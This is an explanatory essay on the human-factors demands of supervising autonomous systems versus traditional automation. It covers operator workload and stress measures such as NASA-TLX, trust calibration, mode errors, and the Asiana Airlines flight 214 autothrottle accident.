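# Cognitive, social and self-regulatory demands of autonomous systems compared with traditional automation

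## Automation, autonomy and the work left to the operator

Supervision is one of the oldest subjects in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In supervision, a machine does the task while a person, the operator, watches it and steps in when needed. Pilots supervise autopilots, and control-room staff supervise chemical plants and power stations. For most of the field's history, these machines carried out functions that their designers had fixed in advance. A growing number now choose between courses of action, so their operators must judge whether an unexpected move is a malfunction or a choice, which earlier operators seldom had to do.

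Researchers disagree about whether this change makes the operator's work harder, easier or just different. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement arises because they define "autonomy" differently.

### Where automation ends and autonomy begins

Traditional automation carries out functions its designers fixed in advance, whereas an autonomous system chooses among courses of action under uncertainty, with some independence from its operator. Midwood (2026) draws roughly this distinction in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also distinguish the two by authority. An automated machine may have plenty of latitude within its task, but its designer or operator decides beforehand the conditions under which it works. An autonomous machine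 has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations it was not designed for.

Usage is often looser than this. The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* quotes Parasuraman and Riley's definition of automation as any function that a machine performs and a person used to perform, which includes autonomous systems. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, roboticists mostly use autonomy to mean the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. That definition is awkward for studying autonomy's demands on the operator, because if autonomy means that the operator has little to do, no experiment could show that autonomous systems are demanding.

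An autopilot is automation. Lyons and colleagues compare setting its heading and altitude to selecting a floor in an elevator. The calculations are sophisticated, but the pilot knows what the device does and can easily check that it is doing it. The same pilot, they suggest, would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted human wingman. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front, is also automation. It handles traffic its designers never saw, but it does so by following a fixed rule. A car that also steers within its lane reaches level 2, or partial automation, on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. Heikoop and colleagues (2019) describe driver assistance as taking over parts of the driving task, but at level 2 the driver still has to supervise all of it.

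A driverless car goes beyond traditional automation because it makes decisions that its designers did not specify case by case. It decides when to pull out, whether to pass a parked van or wait behind it, and which of several predictions about a cyclist to act on. Its autonomy is limited, however, because the passenger chooses the destination.

The software agents of 2025 and 2026 are harder to classify as automated or autonomous. These programs, usually built on a language model, carry out tasks of many steps, such as repairing a piece of code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sets out its own scale, points out that a capable agent can still act with little autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. The user can therefore move the same program from one category to the other by changing a permission setting, without changing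 what the program is able to do.

Lyons and colleagues go further and argue that the distinction between automation and autonomy is "in the eye of the human beholder", because all machines are deterministic and run on algorithms. That premise is doubtful for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, but the conclusion can hold without it. The important thing for operators is being able to predict what the machine will do. An autopilot that its pilot does not understand therefore presents some of the same difficulty as an autonomous aircraft, and a fair comparison of the two must account for what each operator knew.

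### Monitoring and taking over

Traditional automation already left operators with plenty to do. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She looked mainly at process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. The operator's two general duties are then to monitor the machine and to take over (or call someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.

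Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and the output settles smoothly, whereas an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Something is also probably wrong with the process at the moment of takeover, so the situation calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act quickly after an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

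Monitoring may be a worse task for the operator, though it looks easier. From studies of vigilance, or sustained attention to rare signals, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can monitor the source instead, but somebody must then notice when the alarms fail. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem broadly acceptable. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and with more information than a person could. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task", since it is hard to see why human judgement would be good enough to approve these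 decisions if it was not good enough to make them.

The job also affects how operators feel about themselves. It is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives them no chance to maintain the abilities that this responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short paper based on other people's studies and plant experience rather than a new experiment. Later reviewers have found that its main concerns were justified. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, list the problems people have when automation makes them supervise a task instead of performing it: lower vigilance, too much reliance on reliable machines, and a loss of situation awareness, which is knowing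 what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call these collectively the out-of-the-loop problem. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, count the belief that automation reduces the need for people and training among the myths of military purchasing. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply Bainbridge's idea to the field of human factors itself and its reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation.

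Bainbridge reports a preliminary study of control rooms in which Ekkers and colleagues (1979) found that high process complexity was associated with low stress and workload and with good health. So were coherent information and a process that was easy to control. Fast-moving processes were associated with high stress and workload and with poor health. These are correlations, and Bainbridge says she has greatly simplified them, but they suggest that a more complex machine is not necessarily more taxing. Complexity may do operators little harm if they can understand and control it. It remains unclear whether this holds when a complex machine also makes some decisions itself.

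### Demand, workload and stress

Ekkers measured how people felt, not what their jobs required. A demand is what a task requires of a person, whether or not the person can supply it. Workload is the burden that meeting those demands places on a particular person. Stress is the person's reaction, in mood, body and performance, when demands or threats strain the ability to cope. A second aircraft to watch adds the same demand for a veteran as for a trainee, but their workloads may differ greatly. *What to Automate* (2013) raises the concern that complex systems increase task demands and may push operators' cognitive faculties to or beyond their limits.

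An operator's stress can rise for reasons that have little to do with the machine. *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 68 students guided several simulated uncrewed aircraft to targets and photographed them. In one condition the researchers made the task more demanding; in another they gave the students negative feedback on their performance. Both changes raised distress, although the feedback did not add any aircraft to control.

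Gerald Matthews, the psychologist who led that study, reports in his slides for *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* that distress correlates at about 0.5 with the workload people report on a questionnaire. Squaring that correlation shows that the two measures share about a quarter of their variation. An operator may therefore be calm while working very hard, or, like Bainbridge's bored operator, under strain with almost nothing to do. Judging how demanding a machine is therefore takes more than a workload score or a stress score alone.

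### Three kinds of demand

Suppose one operator supervises four uncrewed aircraft searching a stretch of coast for a missing boat. Each aircraft has a planned route and permission to leave it. For fifty minutes almost nothing happens. Then the third aircraft leaves its route and turns inland, and no alarm sounds. It may be avoiding weather or investigating something its software detected, a sensor may have failed, or someone may be deceiving its navigation receiver with false signals (spoofing). The operator can let it go, ask it for more information, or order it back, while the other three aircraft still need watching.

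The staffing in this invented case is plausible. When Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues ran their simulation, a team of two or three people typically controlled a single vehicle, but the researchers expected that one operator would eventually control several with help from automation.

If the third aircraft had a traditional autopilot that followed fixed waypoints, the turn would be good evidence that something was wrong. It would not be proof, because designers often program such aircraft to fly home when they lose their radio link, but there would be few other explanations and an operator could learn them. An aircraft that selects its own detours can turn for too many reasons to learn, so a departure from the plan is much weaker evidence of a problem.

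Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Resilient Autonomous Systems*, divide the challenges of teaming people with autonomous systems into cognitive demands, trust and operator self-regulation. The search for the boat has an example of each.

- **Cognitive demands.** The operator has to work out why the third aircraft turned while keeping track of the other three.
- **Trust.** The operator has to decide how far to rely on the aircraft's choice, with no time to check it. This is the social part of the problem, because an operator may judge a machine that seems to act for reasons somewhat as one judges a colleague.
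- **Self-regulation.** This means managing one's own effort, attention, mood and coping while working. The operator must have stayed alert through fifty dull minutes, and must keep enough confidence to act again if the order to return turns out to be a mistake.

Matthews and colleagues suggest designing systems to signal their capabilities and "intent". They also suggest selecting and training operators, and monitoring their mental state at work, so that the person and the machine can make up for each other's limitations. An experiment cited by Lyons and colleagues gives some support to the design remedy. Participants complied twice as often with a planner's proposal to re-route an uncrewed aircraft when they could see the reason for it, and their compliance was no longer related to how much they trusted the planner. But compliance is an imperfect measure of good judgement, because an operator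 who follows a sound planner more readily when shown its reasons may also follow a faulty one that displays a plausible reason.

None of these three kinds of demand is unique to autonomy. Bainbridge's operators already had to diagnose unfamiliar faults, accept decisions they could not check, and stay attentive in a dull job. Listing such demands therefore cannot show that autonomous systems demand *more* than traditional automation. Two differences might support that stronger claim. The first, described above, is that a departure from the plan is no longer a reliable sign of a fault. The second is that it is less clear what counts as a correct action. An engineer could review the decisions of Bainbridge's computer afterwards and check whether it had followed its rules. An aircraft that chooses under uncertainty can make a sensible choice that ends badly or a poor one that ends well, so an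 operator who tries to learn from the outcome may learn the wrong thing.

### The claim in 2026

Matthews has since extended the argument from operators to users of AI in general. *A new era for stress research* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2024) lists interacting with AI and robots and operating autonomous vehicles among the new sources of stress for individual users. *Personality, identity, and Artificial Intelligence* (Matthews and Bliuc, 2026) identifies three new threats to wellbeing: uncertainty about the basis for an AI's judgements, social stressors from human-like interaction, and loss of self-esteem when AIs surpass people in ability and decision-making authority.

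The three threats match the 2016 categories fairly well, though the last has shifted from self-regulation to self-esteem. Regulating effort and attention is part of managing a task, whereas an operator whose self-esteem suffers because a machine does the job better has a problem that gets worse when the machine performs well.

Matthews and Bliuc also argue that modern AI should differ from conventional computer systems because of its vast cognitive capabilities, its use of natural language, its human-like persona and its history with a particular user. A software agent has most of these features, while the third aircraft over the coast may have few. If they are right, social demands could be greater for a person directing a coding agent than for the operator of an aircraft, even though a mistake with the aircraft may do more harm. Their article sets a research agenda and reports no new data,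 so it restates the 2016 claim without testing it. They also expect AI to free people from some mental drudgery.

### Kaber's objection

David Kaber, a human factors engineer, argues that autonomy should not bring such burdens at all. In *A conceptual framework of autonomous and automated agents*, Kaber (2018) claims that researchers have confused autonomy with automation and so expect the wrong things of it. In Kaber's view, the design of automated systems always centres on the automation, despite even the best human-centred design. An autonomous agent, by contrast, must be viable in its target setting, govern itself in forming goals and filling its roles, and perform its defined tasks independently. Kaber writes that the demands automated agents place on people, tasks and surroundings "should be absent from design of autonomous agents". Kaber repeats this position in a later IEEE SMC talk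 on uncrewed vehicles, *Unmanned Systems Research and a Framework of Autonomous and Automated Agents*, and explains demands as workload, which conflates the requirements of a task with the burden they place on a person.

If "should" states a requirement for designers, existing machines may not meet it. When the third aircraft leaves its operator puzzling over a turn, Kaber can reply that it is not yet a properly autonomous agent, and a study that found heavy demands on the operator would not refute Kaber's position. Kaber and Matthews can then both be right, because Kaber is describing a machine that engineers ought to build and Matthews the machines that operators are likely to get. For now, Matthews's description matters more in practice. Full autonomy is hard enough to achieve that most systems may stay semi-autonomous for an extended period, according to *A Systematic Review of Empirical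 Studies on Situation Awareness*.

Even if an autonomous aircraft made no mistakes, the person responsible for it would still have some work to do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) observe in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that only people bear responsibility for consequences. The operator of the four aircraft will have to explain the third one's detour, and so has a reason to understand it however good it was. *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, which draws on Kaber and Bradshaw for its definition of autonomy, says that agents that need no supervisor must still collaborate and remain transparent to be effective teammates. This leaves someone with the work of reading what the agents display.

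### Whether autonomy is one thing

Bradshaw and colleagues object instead to the assumption that autonomy is a single quantity. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage a task without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have a high or low degree of either, and each combination has its own typical problems.

| Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Trouble, according to Bradshaw and colleagues | In the case of the third aircraft |
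|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Burden | It needs constant help, and the operator more or less flies it |
| High | Low | Under-reliance | It could plan a good detour but must wait for approval |
| Low | High | Over-trust | It is free to leave its route and poor at judging when to |
| High | High | Poorly understood behaviour | The detour is sound, but the operator cannot tell |

NASA under-relied on its early Mars rovers. Failure would have been so costly that the agency had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them instead of letting them use their full capabilities. Both qualities also depend on the setting. A thermostat works unaided in an ordinary house but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore reject numbered levels of autonomy as a basis for planning. They cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon in 2012 to stop debating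 how to define these levels.

This complicates the claim that autonomy is more demanding, because "more autonomy" can change the operator's work in different ways. When a highly capable aircraft no longer needs approval to act, the operator has fewer requests to answer but is left with the harder job of understanding what it does. When a weak aircraft gets the same freedom, the operator has to rescue it more often. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reaches a compatible conclusion about AI teammates, finding that greater autonomy is not always beneficial or always harmful and that much depends on how control is shared and whether the person can maintain awareness.

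Bradshaw and colleagues do not side with Kaber, however. They deny that full autonomy would make collaboration unnecessary, and they contrast the promised benefits of automation with what happened in practice. Machines meant to free people from work created new kinds of cognitive work, often at the wrong times, and machines meant to reduce the need for human knowledge required new knowledge. This comparison, which comes from a 1997 handbook chapter on automation surprises, gives good reason to doubt that a clever machine will simply relieve its operator of work. But it is about automation, so it cannot show that autonomous systems are any worse.

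According to what David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, organisations use any improvement in a system to get more work out of it, at a faster pace. If an aircraft improves until it needs only a quarter of an operator's attention, a manager may well assign that operator four aircraft. The operator is then as busy as before but has four routes to follow instead of one, and part of this extra demand comes from the staffing plan.

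## How demands on an operator are measured

Researchers can count some demands, such as the number of aircraft an operator watches or the alarms that sound in an hour. They have to infer others, such as how much thought a puzzling detour takes, from how people respond to a task. The response may be a rating on a form, a slow reaction to a beep, a wrong answer about where an aircraft is, or a change in heartbeat. These measures often disagree, so the result of an experiment on autonomy can depend on which one the experimenters chose.

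### The NASA Task Load Index

Demands on an operator are usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a short questionnaire that people fill in during a task or just after it. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. They settled on six scales, each running from 0 to 100.

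In the second step of the full procedure in NASA's manual, the person compares every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that did more to make the task taxing. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15.

Suppose the operator of the four search aircraft fills in the form after the shift:

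| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | Success at the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform that well | 70 | 4 | 280 |
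| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Total | | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15, or 64.7. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain mean of the six ratings, which here is 290 ÷ 6, or 48.3. About half the gap arises because the plain mean includes the low physical rating, which this operator considered irrelevant.

Gaps of this size also occur in real data. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had people rate a chart-reading task. The same ratings gave a score of 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without, though only seven people completed that version. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two methods. The unweighted score was sometimes more sensitive to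 changes in the task, sometimes less and sometimes equally so, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". That is fair advice within one experiment, but it is risky to compare a weighted score from a study of autopilots with an unweighted one from a study of autonomous drones.

Even scores that researchers calculated the same way are hard to interpret. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) report that scores in 556 papers averaged 42, and that people who only waited still scored 12.0 and 14.8 in two samples. They also cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a task that scores 80 is not a third more taxing than one that scores 60. In 2006 Hart thought that researchers were still far from a useful "redline" above which workload is too high, but that a pooled analysis of existing studies might help them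 find one.

The total can also hide the differences that matter most when comparing automation with autonomy. An aircraft that plans its own detours might reduce its operator's time pressure but require more thinking, leaving the total unchanged. The separate ratings would show both changes, but they still wouldn't cleanly separate the task from the person. A rating of mental demand is one person's judgement, even though the form labels it a demand. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) ask whether such a rating reflects the external load that causes workload or the experience of workload itself.

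### The Dundee questionnaire

An operator can score the same on the TLX whether absorbed in a task or anxious about it. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire distinguishes these states. Its eleven narrow scales group into three factors: task engagement, distress and worry. Task engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration, and Matthews treats a low score as fatigue. Distress combines tension, unpleasant mood and low confidence. Worry covers self-consciousness, low self-esteem and intrusive thoughts about the task or personal matters.

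Matthews and colleagues used the short version in their experiment with 68 students. It has 21 statements, which people rate on a four-point scale. Examples are "I was determined to succeed" for engagement, "I felt tense" for distress and "I reflected about myself" for worry. Researchers often give the questionnaire before and after a task and study the change, since some people are already tense when they arrive.

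The three factors help predict how well operators perform. In another simulation that Matthews describes, 101 students supervised several uncrewed aircraft for an hour. When the load was high, the more distressed students were less accurate at analysing images and authorising weapon release (correlations of −0.33 and −0.41), and the less engaged students neglected more of both tasks. But none of the three factors correlated significantly with how much the students relied on the automation. The questionnaire is therefore useful for studying self-regulation, at least in students, but of little use for studying trust.

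### Second tasks and sudden questions

Unlike a questionnaire, a secondary task does not depend on people knowing and reporting their own state. In a typical driving experiment, a beep sounds every four to eight seconds and the driver presses a button as fast as possible. If attention is limited, a driver who gives more of it to the road has less left for the beep and reacts more slowly, perhaps while still steering well. Steering performance is a poorer guide to workload because nearly everyone does well on an easy task and badly on a very hard one, so performance varies with workload only at intermediate levels of difficulty.

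Reaction time has a true zero and equal units, which TLX ratings lack, but it too has weaknesses. Matthews and colleagues point out in their 2019 review that experimenters cannot easily control how people divide their attention between the two tasks. Listening for a beep may also barely compete with watching a map, because hearing and vision draw on partly separate capacities. A driver who reacts slowly on a bend may be thinking harder or may have busy hands. During a long, dull watch, regular beeps might keep the operator awake and so remove the problem under study.

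Experimenters can measure situation awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens, asking questions and comparing the answers with the simulator's records. The questions follow the three parts of situation awareness. The operator of the search aircraft might have to say which one has left its route, why, and where it will be in five minutes. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* reports that aviation researchers mainly use this freeze-and-ask test, questions asked during the task, and self-ratings afterwards. Self-ratings are the weakest of these for catching missed events, since an operator who never noticed the aircraft leaving its route has no reason to report poor awareness.

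Autonomy makes the freeze-and-ask test harder to score. When an aircraft follows fixed waypoints, there is one right answer about where it will be in five minutes. But an autonomous aircraft may still be choosing between two detours, in which case the best answer names both possibilities. If the experimenter marks that answer wrong, autonomy will seem to reduce awareness even though the operator understood the situation.

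Measuring situation awareness also cannot replace measuring workload. The two were positively correlated in some of the studies Hart surveyed, negatively correlated in others and uncorrelated in the rest.

### Brain, heart and blood flow

Sensors can monitor an operator continuously without interrupting the task. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, which researchers sort by frequency, from slow theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) to fast beta (14–30) and gamma (30–100) waves. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heartbeat and how much the interval between beats varies. A near-infrared sensor estimates blood oxygen in the front of the brain from how much light the tissue absorbs. Doppler ultrasound measures how fast blood flows through arteries that supply the brain. Eye trackers record how long the gaze rests on one spot and how the pupils respond.

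Researchers usually compare physiological readings with a resting baseline, because people's bodies differ even at rest. They conventionally take strong beta activity and a very regular heartbeat as signs of high workload. Matthews reports that blood flow to the brain slows as people lose engagement.

None of these signs is specific to the demands of a task. The heart also responds to exercise and emotion. In the experiment by Matthews and colleagues, the harder task and the negative feedback both raised fast EEG activity, so an experimenter who saw only the EEG could not have told which of them had caused the rise.

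### When the measures disagree

If all these instruments measured one thing called workload, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, tested this with 150 people who operated a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle while looking for threats, for changes on a display, or for both. The researchers recorded TLX ratings and data from five kinds of sensor. The individual measures were reliable, and several responded to the differences between tasks, but the researchers found no general workload factor. In the correlations Matthews gives for this simulation, none of the eleven physiological measures correlated with the TLX at more than 0.19, so each shared less than 4% of its variation with the TLX.

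Those correlations compare one person with another. A sensor could perform poorly in that comparison and still track changes in a single person's workload, which is what matters when the same operator tries two machines. The 2015 study offers some support for this, since changes between the low- and high-workload conditions pointed to an effort factor that combined heart rate variability with oxygen in the front of the brain.

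Changes in subjective and physiological measures can also differ within a task setting. In four simulation studies that Matthews and colleagues summarise in the 2019 review, every increase in task demands raised subjective workload, but the physiological changes differed between settings. Sometimes harder tasks made the heartbeat more variable and reduced beta activity, the opposite of the conventional signs of higher workload.

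People who report a high workload do not reliably perform worse, either. The same review compares TLX scores with ten measures of performance on attention-demanding tasks, and only four show the expected link. Among 342 people doing a twelve-minute vigilance task, the correlation between overall workload and performance was −0.01. Their answers on the performance scale alone correlated much more strongly with performance, at −0.42, so they had some idea of how well they were doing. Among 173 people in a tiring driving simulation, overall workload was unrelated to how quickly they reacted to a hazard.

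Measures that disagree can each still be useful. In the ground-vehicle simulation, more engaged people detected more changes (a correlation of 0.45) and more distressed people detected fewer (−0.39). Stronger beta activity was also associated with worse detection (−0.26), and the physiological and questionnaire measures predicted performance independently of each other. In a US Army report, *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) argue for combining signals because they are not always highly correlated. This is a sensible way to predict who will miss a target, but it does not produce a single scale for comparing the demands of autonomy with those of automation.

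Better instruments might bring the measures closer together, but Matthews, De Winter and Hancock doubt that the measures would become interchangeable. They consider two responses. One is to define workload as whatever the rating form yields and judge the score by what it predicts. The other is to treat a rating as part of self-regulation, a judgement about oneself that depends on goals and circumstances. A worker may see a moderate load as proof of doing the job properly and a high one as exploitation. On that view, an operator who fears being replaced by a machine might rate the same hour's work differently from one who regards the machine as a tool. An experimenter could then mistake the operator's attitude to an autonomous system for a demand imposed by the system.

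### Trust, teams and new scales

Most of these instruments cover cognitive demands and self-regulation. Trust needs instruments of its own.

| Instrument | Cognitive demands | Trust | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLX | Mental and temporal demand | None | Effort, frustration |
| Dundee questionnaire | Concentration only | None | Engagement, distress, worry |
| Secondary task | Spare attention | None | Lapses during dull work |
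| Freeze-and-ask test | Knowledge of the situation | Only through questions about the machine's plans | None |
| Physiological sensors | Mixed with other causes | No settled sign | Mixed with other causes |
| Trust questionnaire | None | Stated trust | None |
| Record of accepted and rejected proposals | Partly, through errors of judgement | Reliance | None |

Researchers who study the sense of agency use another measure, intentional binding, which depends on how close together in time an action and its effect seem.

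On a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree that a system is, for example, dependable or predictable. Their behaviour may not match their answers, so experimenters also record how often they accept the machine's proposals. Experimenters use this record to assess trust calibration, the match between how far a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is, but the overall acceptance rate is not enough. If an aircraft proposes twenty detours and sixteen are sound, an operator who approves sixteen at random will match the machine's reliability but still approve, on average, about three of the four faulty ones. Experimenters therefore need to count approvals of sound and faulty proposals separately, and with an autonomous machine they first have to decide which proposals were sound.

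Workload is also difficult to measure in teams. Averaging the members' TLX scores leaves out much of the work of coordination, so team workload questionnaires also include ratings of communication, coordination and mutual support. If one team member is a machine, only the human members can complete the questionnaire. Research using the TLX has seldom examined teamwork or trust. Of the 550 studies in Hart's survey, 6% related workload to teamwork and 2% related it to trust.

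Matthews and Bliuc wrote in 2026 that newer scales for trust in AI, humanlikeness and social presence were proliferating, that their quality and validity varied greatly, and that no common model connected the findings. Older, popular questionnaires can also lack evidence of quality. The paper that introduced the NASA Task Load Index (TLX) reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of factor structure, according to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction.

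Weak scales are a particular problem when comparing autonomy with automation, because a question that suits one machine may make no sense for the other. People can say whether a software agent seems to have good intentions, but they may just tick the middle box when asked the same about an autopilot. If the researcher drops the question for the autopilot, the two groups answer different questionnaires and their scores are harder to compare.

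### What a fair comparison must hold constant

These instruments all record responses, so a researcher can attribute a difference in response to autonomy only if little else differs. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017) groups the causes of operator workload under the environment, the task, the equipment and the operator. A fair test of the search aircraft would therefore use the same coast, weather, displays and length of watch for both kinds of machine.

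- The task must be the same, including what counts as success. Designers often give autonomous machines harder missions, and the mission may then cause the extra work.
- The machines must be equally reliable. If the autonomous aircraft makes more mistakes, the experiment compares a good machine with a bad one.
- The operators must be equally well trained. Equal hours may not achieve this, because an aircraft that chooses its own detours has more behaviour to learn. It is better to train both groups to the same standard and report how long each took, since the extra training is a cost of autonomy in its own right.
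- Each operator must supervise the same number of machines, or a staffing decision will look like an effect of autonomy.

Equal reliability is the hardest of these to arrange, because real autonomous systems also differ from automation in how often and in what way they fail. An experimenter could solve this by scripting the flights, so that two groups of operators watch identical aircraft make identical turns. One group would be told the fixed rule behind the turns, and the other would be told only that the aircraft choose for themselves. Any difference in workload, awareness or trust would then come from what the operators knew and believed about the machine. This would isolate the effect of the uncertainty that autonomy creates, but it would leave out everything a real autonomous aircraft does better or worse than an autopilot.

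A study comparing an autonomous system with traditional automation should use the same version of the TLX for both and score it the same way. Hart warns that a very different experience just beforehand can influence how people rate a task, so if the same people try both machines, half should start with each one.

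## System complexity and mode errors

Operators need a mental model of the machine they supervise, an idea of how it behaves that lets them predict what it will do next. The model can leave out most of the engineering, just as people can use thermostats well without knowing what is inside them. But its predictions must be correct in the situations where the operator has to act.

Suppose a machine has ten two-position switches that the operator can set independently. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of settings, and an eleventh switch would double that to 2,048. These totals exaggerate the difficulty if each switch has the same effect however the others are set, because the operator then has only 20 positions to learn. Complexity becomes a serious demand when the effect of one switch depends on another. Ten switches form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so an operator who needs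 to know how every pair behaves has 180 cases to learn. If larger groups of switches interact, the number rises towards 1,024.

Learning the combinations mostly adds to the training operators need. While working, they also have to keep track of which combination the machine is in.

### Mode error and automation surprise

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, trace the idea to work by Donald Norman in 1980. Citing a 1995 article by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, they add that mode errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and when events in its surroundings can change the mode automatically.

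An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was counting on. The operator is left wondering what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. A mode error often ends in a surprise, but the operator may not notice the error for some time. Automation surprise is a broader problem than mode error because a machine can also surprise an operator who has done nothing wrong.

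Operators find some mode changes easier to follow than others. An operator who presses a button to select a mode has a reason to check the display to confirm that it worked. An action taken for another purpose can also change the mode as a side effect, and the operator then has less reason to look. A machine may also change mode by itself, for example when an aircraft reaches its selected altitude. Without an alert, the operator has to predict this kind of change or keep checking the display to catch it.

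Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed nine pilots of medium and large uncrewed aircraft. Each described one occasion when they had stepped in on their own initiative during automated flight and one when the system had called for intervention. In three of the nine cases where the pilot stepped in first, a fault was developing that the system had not yet reported. In two others, the pilot was correcting a mistaken input. When the system had called for the intervention, more of the pilots' accounts dealt with how they worked out the cause while events were still unfolding. Nine people's memories of incidents that ended safely cannot establish how common such events are, but they suggest that operators often still have to diagnose the problem after an alert.

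### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, describes in detail how the crew lost track of a mode.

The autopilot can raise or lower the nose, and the autothrottle moves the levers that control engine thrust. Either can control airspeed, since an aircraft slows down when its nose rises and speeds up when its engines deliver more thrust. The autothrottle controls airspeed only in its speed mode. In a mode called HOLD, it does not move the levers.

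A trainee captain was flying, with an instructor beside him and a first officer observing. According to the accident report extracts that James Albright reproduces, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high five nautical miles from the runway. The trainee had set 3,000 feet in the altitude selector, ready for a climb if he had to abandon the landing. He then tried to descend faster by selecting "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude, which was now above him.

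| Event | What the trainee expected | What the autothrottle did |
|---|---|---|
| He selects flight level change at about 1,550 feet | Less thrust and a faster descent | It left speed mode and added thrust to climb towards 3,000 feet |
| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers back to idle | The autothrottle would control speed again once he let go | It went into HOLD and left the levers at idle |
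| He sets a target speed of 137 knots | The autothrottle would add thrust when the speed fell to 137 | It stayed in HOLD while the speed fell below 137 |
| The aircraft nears its minimum safe speed | Automatic protection would add thrust | It stayed in HOLD, where this protection was not available |

The trainee acted as if the autothrottle were still in speed mode. It had changed to HOLD as a side effect of his pulling back the levers to stop an unexpected climb. He noticed the climb, an automation surprise, at once, but did not notice the mode error that followed. The pilots' displays showed the word HOLD, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three saw the change. The autothrottle stayed in that mode for about 70 seconds, until the instructor pushed the levers forward roughly seven seconds before impact. The speed fell as low as 103 knots.

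Even a pilot who read HOLD on the display would have needed to know whether the autopilot was controlling the speed to tell if this was dangerous. The autothrottle had also been in HOLD about five minutes earlier, but this was harmless because the autopilot was controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose. After the trainee disconnected the autopilot, HOLD meant that no automatic system was controlling the speed.

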